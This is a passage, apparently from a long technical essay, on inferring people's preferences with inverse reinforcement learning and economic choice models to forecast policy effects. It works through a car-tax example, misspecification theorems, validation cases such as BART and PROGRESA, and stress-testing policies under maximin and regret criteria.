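Assuming the wrong amount of noise multiplies every inferred value by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. It can still distort a forecast if the analyst measures the size of a policy separately, as with the car tax. The Boltzmann model's tolerance under the weaker standard is less useful for policy than it looks, because a ministry needs to know how many people will take the better of two actions, and a population in which 51 percent do meets that standard just as well as one in which 99 percent do.

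None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), a summary for general readers, calls the result on discounting somewhat surprising, because analysts often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. Both standards require exact agreement, though, and in 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. They later proved that this isn't guaranteed.

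### How wrong can the reward be?

To prove it, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, needed a way to measure the distance between two rewards. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes every number but not what is best, while a tiny reward and its exact reverse have nearly the same numbers and opposite implications. Skalse and Abate therefore strip each reward of everything that doesn't affect the ranking of decision rules, such as potential shaping, and rescale what remains to a length of one. The distance is half the length of the straight line between the results:

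d = ½ ‖r₁ − r₂‖

At a distance of 0, the two rewards rank all decision rules in the same order. At the maximum of 1, they rank them in the opposite order, so the best decision rule under one reward is the worst under the other. A reward that ranks all decision rules equally is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't. (Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated, but by their formula the distance between unrelated rewards is about 0.71.) The maximum regret, or the most anyone can lose by following the inferred reward instead of the true one, is proportional to the distance.

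They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. An analyst could get an equally good guarantee by ignoring the data and assuming people don't care about anything.

An analyst who assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward. For example, suppose two car buyers both have a discount factor of 0.94, but the analyst assumes 0.95. One buyer has ordinary tastes. The other gets an extra 94 from buying the car and loses an extra 100 a year later. Since 0.94 × 100 = 94, the extras cancel out and both buy equally often, so the analyst infers the same reward for both. But at a discount factor of 0.95, the extras add up to 94 − 95 = −1, so the same reward can't be right for both buyers. The error has no upper limit because the extras could be any size.

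Mistakes about the dynamics have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which a slippery floor sends a third of rightward moves diagonally up and a third diagonally down. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any move to the right, and another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one. On the slippery floor both give 1 on average, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor every move is straight, so the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. An analyst who watches people on the slippery floor but believes it is dry can infer the opposite of what those people want.

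Small errors in observed behaviour can be even worse in theory. For any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, including both noisy ones, the distance can come arbitrarily close to 1. For example, if 50.1 percent of households save but the analyst records 49.9 percent, the inferred preference is the reverse of the true one. This should worry anyone building a machine to maximise the inferred reward, since the machine would always borrow. It matters much less for simulating people, because the simulated households, like the real ones, are almost indifferent, and about half of them will save either way.

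### How likely are the worst cases?

The extra gain of 94 and loss of 100 in the discounting example are absurdly large next to a car worth 1.5. The error equals the gap between the discount factors multiplied by the deferred amount, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1 here and 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 for the impatient household. If the only deferred amount is a tax of 2 and the discount factor is off by 0.01, the error in the reward is 0.02, and the prediction moves by about half a percentage point. Economic models often restrict rewards in this way, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that doing so might avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction has to be true of the people in question.

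Large deferred amounts can also be realistic. A benefit of 1 a year forever is worth 20 today at a discount factor of 0.95, but only about 16.7 at 0.94. A small error in the discount factor therefore usually matters little in simulations of a tax due next year, but it can matter a lot in simulations of pension, education or housing policy.

Some evidence suggests that better models of choice help. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The theorems are consistent with this because they concern the worst possible reward rather than a typical one.

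Villin and colleagues give a more reassuring guarantee for active IRL, with an error that grows only in proportion to how far people fall short of optimal behaviour. In the car example, a patient household with the same taste for cars would buy only 40 percent of the time under the old tax. The real household buys 62 percent of the time, which leaves it about 0.10 short of the best possible reward, measured by the patient household's standards and including the bonus for randomness. Under the new tax, a simulated household that follows the inferred reward also falls about 0.10 short. As the guarantee would lead us to hope, the loss hasn't grown. But with this loss, the simulation predicts that 60 percent of households buy when 38 percent do. A small loss of reward is good enough for a robot, but a ministry needs to predict the share of buyers accurately because its revenue depends on it.

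### Fitting the bias as well as the reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) says that a method for inferring what people want must either assume how they choose or learn it from data. Estimating people's biases along with their wants would avoid assuming that they are patient and consistent, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to learn both from the same choices. A household that saves 62 percent of the time may prefer saving and usually do what it wants, or prefer borrowing and usually do the opposite. The second explanation is implausible, but it fits the choices equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

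Some biases also need a different kind of model, and not just a different number. Psychologists have found that people's impatience is often better described by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t periods away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so they fall steeply at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership that costs 1 to buy. Exercising then costs 16 in effort and brings a benefit of 30 one period later. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

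−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so the person buys. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0, so the person goes home. An analyst who assumes ordinary discounting has to conclude that the person enjoys owning a gym membership.

Someone who foresees this change of heart won't buy a membership, because an unused one is worth −1. But if the gym fines members 2 for staying away, they will prefer exercising to paying the fine. A buyer can then expect to follow the original plan, so the penalty makes the membership worth buying. No reward can reproduce this response in a model with ordinary discounting, because penalizing one of a consistent person's later options can never make buying more attractive. An analyst who wants to simulate deposits, deadlines or automatic pension contributions therefore needs a model that allows for changes of mind.

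Skalse and Abate prove that if people don't discount exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to work out what would be best for them, even when the model uses the right discounting formula. Part of the difficulty is deciding what "best" means for someone who always wants to exercise tomorrow but changes their mind when the day comes.

In practice, models with more realistic biases can predict people's actions better. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. They compared standard adversarial IRL, in which people plan indefinitely far ahead, with a version in which people look ahead a limited number of steps that varies with the situation. The table shows how often each method's most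 likely action matched the person's in episodes held out from fitting.

| Method | Crossing a road | Overtaking on a highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed, short planning horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Planning horizon varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour copied, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modelling limited foresight helped considerably, although the new method also differs from the standard one in other ways, such as leaving out the shaping term. Copying behaviour still predicted best. The inferred reward did not change much. The rewards from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.75 in the road task and 0.86 on the highway, while rerunning the same method with a different random start gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.87.

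The held-out episodes had different maps or traffic, but the task and its scoring stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that the new model describes people better in familiar conditions, but it doesn't show that the model's reward would transfer. To test that, researchers could change the collision penalty or the time limit, predict what the same people will do, and then compare the predictions with their behavior.

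Kim and colleagues looked for outside evidence that they were measuring foresight. On the road task, people whose inferred horizon varied less reported more anxiety on a questionnaire (a correlation of −0.30). When the researchers controlled for how well people had scored, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. On the highway, impulsive people changed their horizon more when another car was near, but that measure was inconsistent between training runs, so it can't yet reliably separate bias from taste.

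A new policy can also change how people choose by putting them in a situation they haven't yet learned to handle. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of human behaviour in reward inference assume a fixed decision rule, and it studies people who are still learning. Data from the first year of a tax reform may well come from such people.

### Relaxing the assumption about noise

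The assumption that people's private shocks follow a Gumbel distribution can also be wrong. In a simulation, *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) shows that inferring preferences with the wrong noise distribution leaves an error even when the analyst knows the exact probability of every choice, so more data would not remove it.

In *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, Christensen and Connault (2019) developed a method to measure how much a policy prediction depends on the assumed distribution. They point out that this distribution affects the prediction twice, when the analyst infers the reward and again when simulating the new policy. Their method considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the usual one, keeps those that can still explain the observed behaviour, and finds the smallest and largest predictions they allow. There are infinitely many such distributions,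 but they show that the search reduces to a problem with only a few unknowns, which a computer can solve easily.

In the car example, the patient model predicts that 60 percent of households will buy when the tax is due at purchase. If the noise can follow any distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 from the Gumbel, the prediction ranges from about 57 to 62 percent. These distributions are so close to the Gumbel that an analyst who could observe the shocks of a hundred households would usually fail to notice the difference. With no limit on the divergence, the prediction ranges from 0 to 62 percent, because the data don't show how many buyers were close to changing their minds.

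The range is narrow but doesn't include the true figure of 38 percent. The method varies only the noise and keeps the rest of the model fixed, including the discount factor of 0.95. It reliably tests whether the Gumbel assumption drives the result, but a narrow range is no reason to trust the other assumptions.

Christensen and Connault also warn against testing only tiny departures from the usual distribution. They applied their method to firms entering a market and to a model of repeated choices over time. In the second case, they found that a prediction could move much further in one direction than in the other, which a test based on tiny departures can miss.

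### Refitting under rival models

A simpler check, which also covers the other assumptions, is to refit the reward under several plausible models of choice and compare their predictions for the new policy. For the car tax, two alternative models might assume that people are patient but inattentive. In one, buyers notice only half of any tax, while in the other they notice all of a tax paid at purchase but only half of a tax due later.

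| Assumed model of choice | Inferred worth of the car | Buy if tax is due in one year (observed) | Buy if tax is due in two years | Buy if tax is due at purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.95 | 2.40 | 62% | 64% | 60% |
| Same, with bell-curve noise | 2.47 | 62% | 64% | 60% |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 2.30 | 62% | 66% | 57% |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 1.50 | 62% | 73% | 38% |
| Discount factor 0.95, half of any tax noticed | 1.45 | 62% | 63% | 61% |
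| Discount factor 0.95, half of a deferred tax noticed | 1.45 | 62% | 63% | 37% |

All six models fit the observed behaviour perfectly, so comparing their fit cannot distinguish them, yet their predictions for the new policy range from 37 to 61 percent. The two inattentive models share the same inferred reward, so inspecting the reward could not reveal that their predictions differ. An analyst simulating the new policy therefore needs both the reward and the choice model used to infer it.

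The table also shows which further data would help. If some dealers had let customers pay the tax after two years, a share of 73 percent would point to impatience and 63 or 64 percent would count against it, provided that customers hadn't chosen their dealer for its payment terms. To separate the two kinds of inattention, the analyst would instead need to observe people who paid some other charge at purchase, or run an experiment that varies whether the same charge is due immediately or later.

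Without such data, the analyst should report the full range from 37 to 61 percent and name the assumption responsible for it. The recommendation is brittle if the ministry would adopt the new tax only when at least half of households kept buying cars. A more precise estimate from any one of the six models would not make it less brittle.

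## Checking simulated people against real people under a policy not used for fitting

All six car-tax models reproduce the 62 percent of households that bought under the old tax, so an analyst can tell them apart only by observing people under a different tax. The standard check in machine learning uses data from the old policy alone. The analyst sets aside a random share of the data, fits the model to the rest, and scores it by the probability it assigns to the choices set aside. That score depends on the reward only through the choice probabilities under the old policy, so the true reward and its rival in the loan example would score exactly the same, although they predict different choices under the moratorium. A random hold-out does detect a model that has fitted quirks of its sample, but that is a different fault. Setting aside the most recent data is little better if conditions barely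 changed in the meantime, as with the later trips in the Google Maps study.

### Holding out a whole policy

Keane and Wolpin (2007), in *Exploring the usefulness of a nonrandom holdout sample for model validation*, recommend building confidence in forecasts of large changes by holding out a group that differs markedly from the fitting sample in the policy whose effects the model is meant to forecast. For the car tax, an analyst could fit the model to towns where the tax is due after a year, then predict sales in a town where it is due at purchase.

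The analyst should compare the predicted effect of the policy with the measured effect. The error in the predicted effect is the behaviour gap under the new policy minus the gap under the old one. This is the same kind of difference that can reverse the ranking of two policies. Comparing only the predicted and measured levels of behaviour under the new policy is a much easier test. For example, if 97 percent of children already attend school, almost any model will predict attendance well under a new school grant.

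The model should also be compared with a baseline, most obviously one that copies past behaviour. If the policy doesn't change any of the baseline's inputs, the baseline predicts no effect, so its error equals the real effect. A model with an inferred reward has a smaller error only if it predicts the right direction and less than twice the real effect. One famous forecast barely met even this low standard.

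Analysts should also commit to a prediction before they see the outcome. From a Bayesian standpoint, holding out data is wasteful, because all of it could help compare models. *On the Use of Holdout Samples for Model Selection* (Schorfheide and Wolpin, 2012) offers a possible justification for doing so anyway. Holding out data can discourage researchers from modifying their models after looking at the data, which exaggerates how well the models fit. But the incentive is weak if the researchers already know the held-out result.

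### San Francisco's new railway

The best-known success in this field is Daniel McFadden's forecast for BART, the rail system that opened around San Francisco in the early 1970s. According to his account in Access Magazine (2002), the official forecast was about 15 percent of work trips. His team surveyed commuters before the opening, inferred what they wanted from how they travelled, and predicted 6.3 percent. The actual figure was 6.2 percent.

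The original test gave a less favorable result. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) describes a softmax model fitted to the choices of 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car or took a bus. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as cost, travel time and walking time. Its weights implied that workers would pay about 2.4 times their hourly after-tax wage to avoid an hour's walk. To forecast BART use, Train described the new service by the same features and assumed that its unmeasured qualities matched those of the bus. Adding an option to a softmax model only requires adding its term to the sum in the denominator.

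The table gives percentages of workers. The first column comes from the group sizes in Train's earlier sample, and the others come from his two comparisons.

| Way of getting to work | Before BART | Full forecast | Actual | Forecast without walking to BART | Actual on that basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.6 | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Sharing a car | 23.1 | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
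| Bus | 21.3 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | – | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The full forecast for BART was nearly double the actual share. Most of the error came from overestimating how many people would walk to the station. The model predicted that 7.5 percent of workers would, but only four people in the sample did, or 0.6 percent. Train then removed those four people and the option of walking to BART, and recalculated. The result matches McFadden's published figures for all four ways of travelling, to the decimal. The well-known 6.3 percent forecast therefore appears to exclude the option the model got most wrong, and Train could only have known to exclude it after BART had opened.

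McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. He didn't mention that the forecast had changed.

Train found that the softmax rule did not explain all of the error. The rule makes a new option draw from every existing one in proportion to its share, whereas rail presumably competes more with the bus than with the car. Two models without this property still overpredicted total public transport use by 35 and 22 percent, compared with 37 percent for the original. He tentatively blamed some drawback of walking to BART that the data didn't record, and a computer map of the later bus network that made walks to the bus look too short.

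The model was more accurate than an assumption of no change on some measures and less accurate on others. Its forecast of BART's share was off by 5.5 percentage points, while a forecast of zero riders would have been off by 6.8 and the official forecast of 15 percent was off by even more. For public transport as a whole, the old share of 21.3 percent was closer to the actual 18.9 percent than the model's 25.9 percent was. Across all four ways of travelling, the model assigned about 7 percent of workers to the wrong one, compared with about 11 percent for the old shares. These comparisons are rough because the workers surveyed before and after were different people. Still, the model seems to have been useful for predicting how many passengers buses would lose to BART, but poor at predicting whether BART would get people out of their cars.

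### School grants in Mexico

A stronger test comes from PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and pays poor rural families whose children attend school regularly. For its evaluation, the programme randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the grants from autumn 1998 and 186 to serve as controls. The grants averaged 55 dollars a month, about a quarter of family income.

*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) fitted a model of parents who decide whether to have another child and which of their children will study, work or stay at home. The fitting data came from control families and from treated families before the grants began, so no family in the data had received a grant.

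The model could still predict the response because many children worked for pay, at wages that varied. Sending a child to school costs the family the wage w that the child could have earned, and a grant of b lowers that cost to w − b. If parents treat a peso of grant like a peso of their child's wages, their choices in places where children earn less show roughly how parents would respond to a grant. An analyst needs this kind of past price variation to convert money into units of reward. Where children don't work for wages, the method would need another source of variation.

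Among treated children aged 12 to 15, predicted and actual attendance in 1998 differed by less than a percentage point, at 74.9 and 74.4 percent for girls and 77.1 and 76.3 percent for boys. The errors were larger within narrower age groups:

| Children in grant villages | Number | Actual attendance | Predicted attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–13 | 145 | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| Boys aged 12–13 | 141 | 89.4% | 87.6% |
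| Girls aged 14–15 | 78 | 57.3% | 51.3% |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 121 | 61.2% | 65.6% |

The samples are so small that chance could explain both the errors and some of the close agreement. The margin of error on attendance for all 223 girls is about 6 points either way, and allowing for similarities between children in the same village would widen it.

The predicted effects are more informative than the levels. The model predicted that the grants would raise girls' attendance by 10.1 points, and the measured increase was between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on the method of calculation. It predicted similar effects for boys, but the measured ones were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. The model was therefore clearly more accurate than a forecast of no change for girls, but not for boys. These results cover only families without land. When Todd and Wolpin included landowners, the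 measured effect for boys was about as large as for girls, so the gap between the predicted and measured effects for boys may be partly noise.

The model did worst for children who were behind in school but had finished sixth grade, overpredicting attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. The government would especially want accurate predictions for this group, because these children were old enough to work and had to decide whether to go on to secondary school, where the grants were largest. But the experiment measured their response imprecisely.

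Other researchers had already evaluated the programme when Todd and Wolpin wrote their paper, so this wasn't a blind forecast. Keeping the treated families' later choices out of the fit prevented the algorithm from using them, but Todd and Wolpin could still have preferred a specification that gave sensible answers. There is no sign that they did, and they reported the failures.

The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), keeps the same design and uses the model to simulate alternatives to the programme. In the working paper, one alternative was a grant schedule that would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment supports this recommendation only indirectly, because it tested only the programme's own schedule, and the response to the alternative is a prediction from the model.

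### Pensions, careers and sales commissions

Todd and Wolpin summarise two earlier tests that included a statistical model for comparison. In 1982, a firm whose pension rules encouraged workers to stay until 55 offered a bonus to those over 55 who retired. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise fitted models to earlier data and forecast how many would leave. A model in which workers weigh up their future pay and pensions forecast the departures better than a standard statistical model without such planning. In the second test, Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin forecast men's later careers from their earlier ones. Their model with inferred rewards predicted white-collar employment better, while a purely statistical model predicted blue-collar employment better. This test didn't involve a new policy, so it is weaker evidence about transfer.

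In 2011, Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair reported on a contact-lens maker that acted on such a model. The firm had paid its salespeople a salary plus commission on sales between a quota and a ceiling. This gave them reasons to time their effort, and to avoid selling so much that the firm would raise the next period's quota. Misra and Nair inferred how much each salesperson disliked effort, simulated other pay plans, and recommended dropping the quotas and the ceiling. The firm adopted a new plan along these lines, and Misra and Nair report that behaviour changed as predicted and revenue rose.

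Unlike the Mexican study, this one tested the recommendation itself, on people whose pay depended on it. But the firm changed its plan without a randomised control group, so part of the rise in revenue could have other causes. A manager could also guess without a model that a salesperson who earns nothing for sales above a ceiling will stop selling there, so the main test of a model is how well it predicts the size of the rise in sales when the ceiling is removed.

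### When economic models predict better than black boxes

Each of these tests covers one change of policy. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses data from several settings. An analyst fits a model on some settings, tests it on the others, and repeats this for different splits. The analyst then uses the spread of the errors to forecast the model's error in a setting nobody has observed yet.

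Andrews and colleagues compared economic models with black boxes on experiments in which people state the sure amount of money that they value as much as a gamble. The economic models assume that people weight each payoff by its probability or, in some versions, by a distorted probability. The black boxes look for patterns without assuming anything about what people want. When the training and test data came from the same group of people, the black boxes were slightly better in most groups. Andrews and colleagues then tested each method on new groups and divided its error by the lowest error achievable there. The middle 90 percent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for the leading economic model, cumulative prospect theory, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a black box that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Both methods could do nearly as well as possible, but the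 random forest's errors were sometimes much larger.

When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had faced the same gambles, economic models and black boxes transferred equally well. The economic models did better only when the gambles changed. By analogy, a ministry could reasonably use a model that imitates past behaviour to predict how people in another region will respond to an existing tax, but economic structure would be more useful if the tax were new. A 2025 review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, connects Andrews and colleagues' finding with a 2019 result that structural models gave better recommendations than black boxes on cash transfers in new contexts.

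The calculated range of errors is valid only if the new setting resembles a random draw from the same collection as the old ones, or departs from it by a limited amount. A new group of experimental subjects may meet this condition, but halving a tax that has been high for decades probably doesn't.

### Policies designed on simulated players

Machine-learning researchers have run a different kind of test, in which an algorithm searches for the best policy in a simulated game and real people then play under it. This tests the recommendation directly, and researchers can repeat an online game with as many groups as they can pay for. However, most of these studies don't infer rewards.

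In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train simulated workers, who gathered materials and built houses, to pursue a reward that the researchers had specified. A second algorithm set the workers' income taxes. In the simulation, its tax schedule improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 percent over one based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, whose work is a standard guide to optimal taxation. The researchers then tested both schedules on paid online participants, without recalibrating the algorithm's schedule. The two schedules produced similar trade-offs, although the algorithm's did better on another measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

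Zheng and colleagues describe their tax schedule as effective with people. It matched an established formula, which is a respectable result, but the predicted 16 percent advantage over that formula largely disappeared. If the true difference was near zero, a forecast of no difference would have been more accurate. The simulated workers had learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. They also had far more practice than any participant could get, and nobody had checked that their reward matched what participants wanted.

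Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained simulated players to imitate people. In a 2022 study, players with unequal amounts of money decided how much to put into a common fund, and a rule divided the proceeds. The researchers used neural networks trained on human play to find a rule that would win votes, then let new groups of people choose between rules. A majority preferred the algorithm's rule to the standard alternatives. In a 2025 study, people received shares of a common resource and decided how much to give back. The researchers again trained an algorithm on simulated players, and it learned to allocate generously when resources were plentiful and to temporarily give less to players who kept too much. With real players, its rule sustained a larger surplus than the alternatives tested. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated it, and players preferred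 the simpler rule.

Copies of past behaviour worked under new policies here, although they would normally be expected to fail. This is probably because the policy reaches a player in these games as an amount of money. If people in the training data received many different amounts, a new rule mostly produces familiar situations in a new order. The copies would be less reliable under a rule that players had to understand in advance, such as a fine announced for next month. The participants also played for small sums in short sessions, so these studies can't show how people would respond to a tax on their income.

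### A short and favourable record

There are other tests, and *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) surveys research that combines randomised trials with structural models. But such tests are uncommon, because each needs a model, a new policy, good data from before and after, and a researcher willing to risk being wrong in public. Models that pass are also much easier to publish than models that fail. A researcher whose model misses the held-out effect can revise it until it matches, and readers may never learn how many versions there were. The BART failure was published in conference proceedings from 1977, but McFadden was still citing the near-perfect figure a quarter of a century later. The published successes therefore probably overstate how often such forecasts work.

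The new policies were also closer to the old ones than they may seem. BART was a new service, but the analyst could describe it in minutes and dollars, like the bus. The school grant lowered the cost of schooling, which already varied with children's wages. The pension bonus and the sales plan changed how much people were paid for things they already did. In each case, the analyst knew the size of the change and had seen people respond to something comparable. None of the policies mainly changed the risks that follow from people's choices, as a debt moratorium does. Rewards that fit equally well can differ most in their predictions for that kind of policy.

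The successful forecasts also used economists' models, which had a modest number of weights and were built with a lot of thought about what varied in the data. None used adversarial or active IRL, so they are weak evidence for the newer methods. Lickel's plan to simulate financial crises would apply a newer method to the kind of policy whose effects are hardest to forecast. It may work, but the PROGRESA result is no reason to assume it will.

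### What a small pilot adds

A government with no suitable past policy to hold out can get held-out data by trying the new policy on a few hundred people. Suppose the finance ministry collects the car tax at purchase from 200 randomly chosen households, and 80 of them (40 percent) buy. The model with a discount factor of 0.95 predicted that 60 percent would buy, and the model with a factor of 0.5 predicted 38 percent. The result is several million times more probable under the second model than under the first.

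The same pilot barely distinguishes impatience from inattention. If households are patient but notice only half of a deferred tax, 37 percent should buy, and the pilot's result is only about 1.3 times more probable if they are impatient instead. The ministry could distinguish the two better by letting a second group of 200 pay after two years. The impatient model predicts that 73 percent of this group will buy, and the inattentive model predicts 63 percent. A pilot is therefore most useful if the ministry first lists the models that still fit and then tests the version of the policy for which their predictions differ most. Active IRL uses the same idea, but here the people are real and the uncertainty covers how they choose as well as what they want.

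Pilot data can also allow an analyst to relax an assumption in the model. Todd and Wolpin had to assume that parents treat grant money like a child's wages, because no family in their fitting data had received a grant. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago included choices that families made under the programme in their fitting data, so they could estimate separate effects for grant money and wages. But they could no longer use those choices as an independent test. If a pilot includes several versions of a grant, an analyst can fit the model to some and hold out another for testing.

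People in a pilot can behave differently than they would under the full policy. They may respond differently to a tax cut they expect to end, as in Lucas's example of the temporary investment credit. A six-month pilot of a lower car tax, for instance, would attract people who had planned to buy later. A pilot with 200 households also won't change car prices or dealers' margins, whereas a national reform might change both. The control group can also respond if it expects to join later. Todd and Wolpin considered this possibility for a programme in Mexico and argued that it was unlikely to matter, since their model fitted the control families about as well after the programme began as before.

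The short length of experiments is a harder problem. An experiment that lasts a year or two measures how grants affect families whose children are already partway through school. It can't show whether parents who expect grants from the start will have more children or keep them in school without interruption. Todd and Wolpin used their model to simulate these lifetime effects, but checking the predictions would require following families for decades. A ministry could at least record its long-run forecast when the programme begins and compare it with attendance every few years.

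## Stress-testing a policy against people who behave differently

Testing against held-out policies and pilots rarely narrows the plausible models of behaviour to one. In the car-tax pilot, for example, impatient and inattentive buyers remained almost equally plausible. A stress test helps an authority choose a policy despite this uncertainty. The analyst lists the ways people might differ from the standard simulation and uses evidence to set a range for each difference. The simulated people then adapt to every candidate policy in every case, and the analyst scores the results. The authority applies a criterion to these scores to choose a policy, and different criteria can favour different policies for the same scores.

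### What to vary, and by how much

Besides people's tastes, such as how much they value a car, the analyst should vary the noise in their choices, how far ahead they plan, the mix of groups in the population, and which outcome they settle on when several are stable.

Theorists often study such problems as Stackelberg games, in which a leader such as a government commits to an action and followers respond to it. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes the noise in followers' choices with a rationality coefficient, which is zero for followers who ignore the leader. An analyst who changes such a coefficient must also refit the reward so that the model still fits the data. If the noise in the car example doubled and nothing else changed, the model would predict that 56 percent of households buy under the old tax, when 62 percent actually do. Refitting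 the reward raises the inferred worth of the car from 2.4 to 2.9. The refitted model predicts that 61 percent will buy when the tax is due at purchase. The original model predicted 60 percent, so doubling the noise barely changes this prediction.

The mix of groups is harder to vary because the number of combinations grows quickly. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) starts from the standard problem, in which the leader knows how common each type of follower is and maximises its average payoff. Ten followers, each of one of three types, can form 59,049 combinations. If followers of the same type are interchangeable, only the number of each type matters, which leaves 66 combinations.

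When people's choices depend on one another, a policy can have more than one stable outcome. Suppose a government subsidises a payment system that is worth using only if most shops accept it. Everyone using it and nobody using it are both stable outcomes. Economists usually assume that followers will settle on the outcome the leader (here, the government) likes best. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) has the leader plan for the worst stable outcome instead, and gives an example in which assuming the best outcome leads to disaster.

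The ranges should come from evidence, such as confidence intervals, pilots or studies of similar people. For Iowa corn farmers, Hao and colleagues' estimated range for the discount factor is a better guide than the customary range. But people can distort the evidence if they know how an authority will use it. Firms in a tax pilot, for instance, have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they respond. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the follower knows how the leader learns and can manipulate what the leader observes. The paper derives limits on how well a broad class of learning methods can do in this game. In one example, though, the manipulation partly corrects a bias in the leader's estimates.

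### Three criteria, three car taxes

Suppose the finance ministry can collect the car tax at purchase, after one year or after two, and values a payment a year from now at 95 percent of the same payment today. The table gives the value of the revenue from 100 households, in units of the tax on one car. Every row fits the observed 62 percent, and the households adapt to each policy.

| Model of car buyers | Tax at purchase | After one year | After two years |
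|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.95 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 57.4 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 37.8 | 59.1 | 66.0 |
| Half of any tax noticed | 61.1 | 59.1 | 57.2 |
| Half of a deferred tax noticed | 36.6 | 59.1 | 57.2 |

Under the standard model, in the top row, collecting the tax at purchase raises the most revenue. A ministry that wants the highest guaranteed revenue would choose the column whose lowest figure is highest, which means keeping the tax due after one year. This criterion is called maximin.

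Judging policies by regret, meaning the shortfall from the best policy for each kind of buyer, leads to yet another choice. The largest regret is about 28 for collecting at purchase, 7 for waiting one year and 4 for waiting two, so a ministry that wants to limit its largest regret should wait two years. Averaging the five rows also favours two years, but only narrowly, and it assumes that all five models are equally likely.

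Maximin ranks policies only by their worst case. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this can be extremely conservative, and use an approximation of regret instead. But under regret, adding another policy to the list can change the ranking of the existing ones. The ministry doesn't have to choose between maximin and regret to see that, compared with the current tax, collecting at purchase gains at most 2 and can lose more than 22.

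### Four ways to explore the cases

A table can cover five models, but most simulations have too many uncertain settings to try every combination. The simplest solution is to sample combinations at random, then report how often each policy comes first and how badly it can do. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, changed the settings of a COVID-19 simulation fitted to US data and found that their recommended policies still worked when the simulation over- or underestimated infection rates. An incorrect infection rate is an error in the dynamics, so this check gives little evidence about whether the policies would still work if the simulation were wrong about what people want.

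Sampling can miss rare failures. If a policy fails in one percent of cases, a hundred random draws will miss the failure 37 percent of the time. Independent random changes to many settings also tend to cancel out.

Global sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain settings matter most. For a setting x and a prediction Y, the usual measure is

S(x) = Var( E[Y | x] ) / Var(Y)

or the share of the variance in Y that would remain if everything except x were averaged out. Suppose the analyst doesn't know whether car buyers have a discount factor of 0.95 or 0.5, or whether they notice all of a deferred tax or only half. Refitting the model for each combination gives these shares of buyers when the tax is due at purchase:

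| | Notice all of a deferred tax | Notice half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.95 | 60% | 37% |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 38% | 27% |

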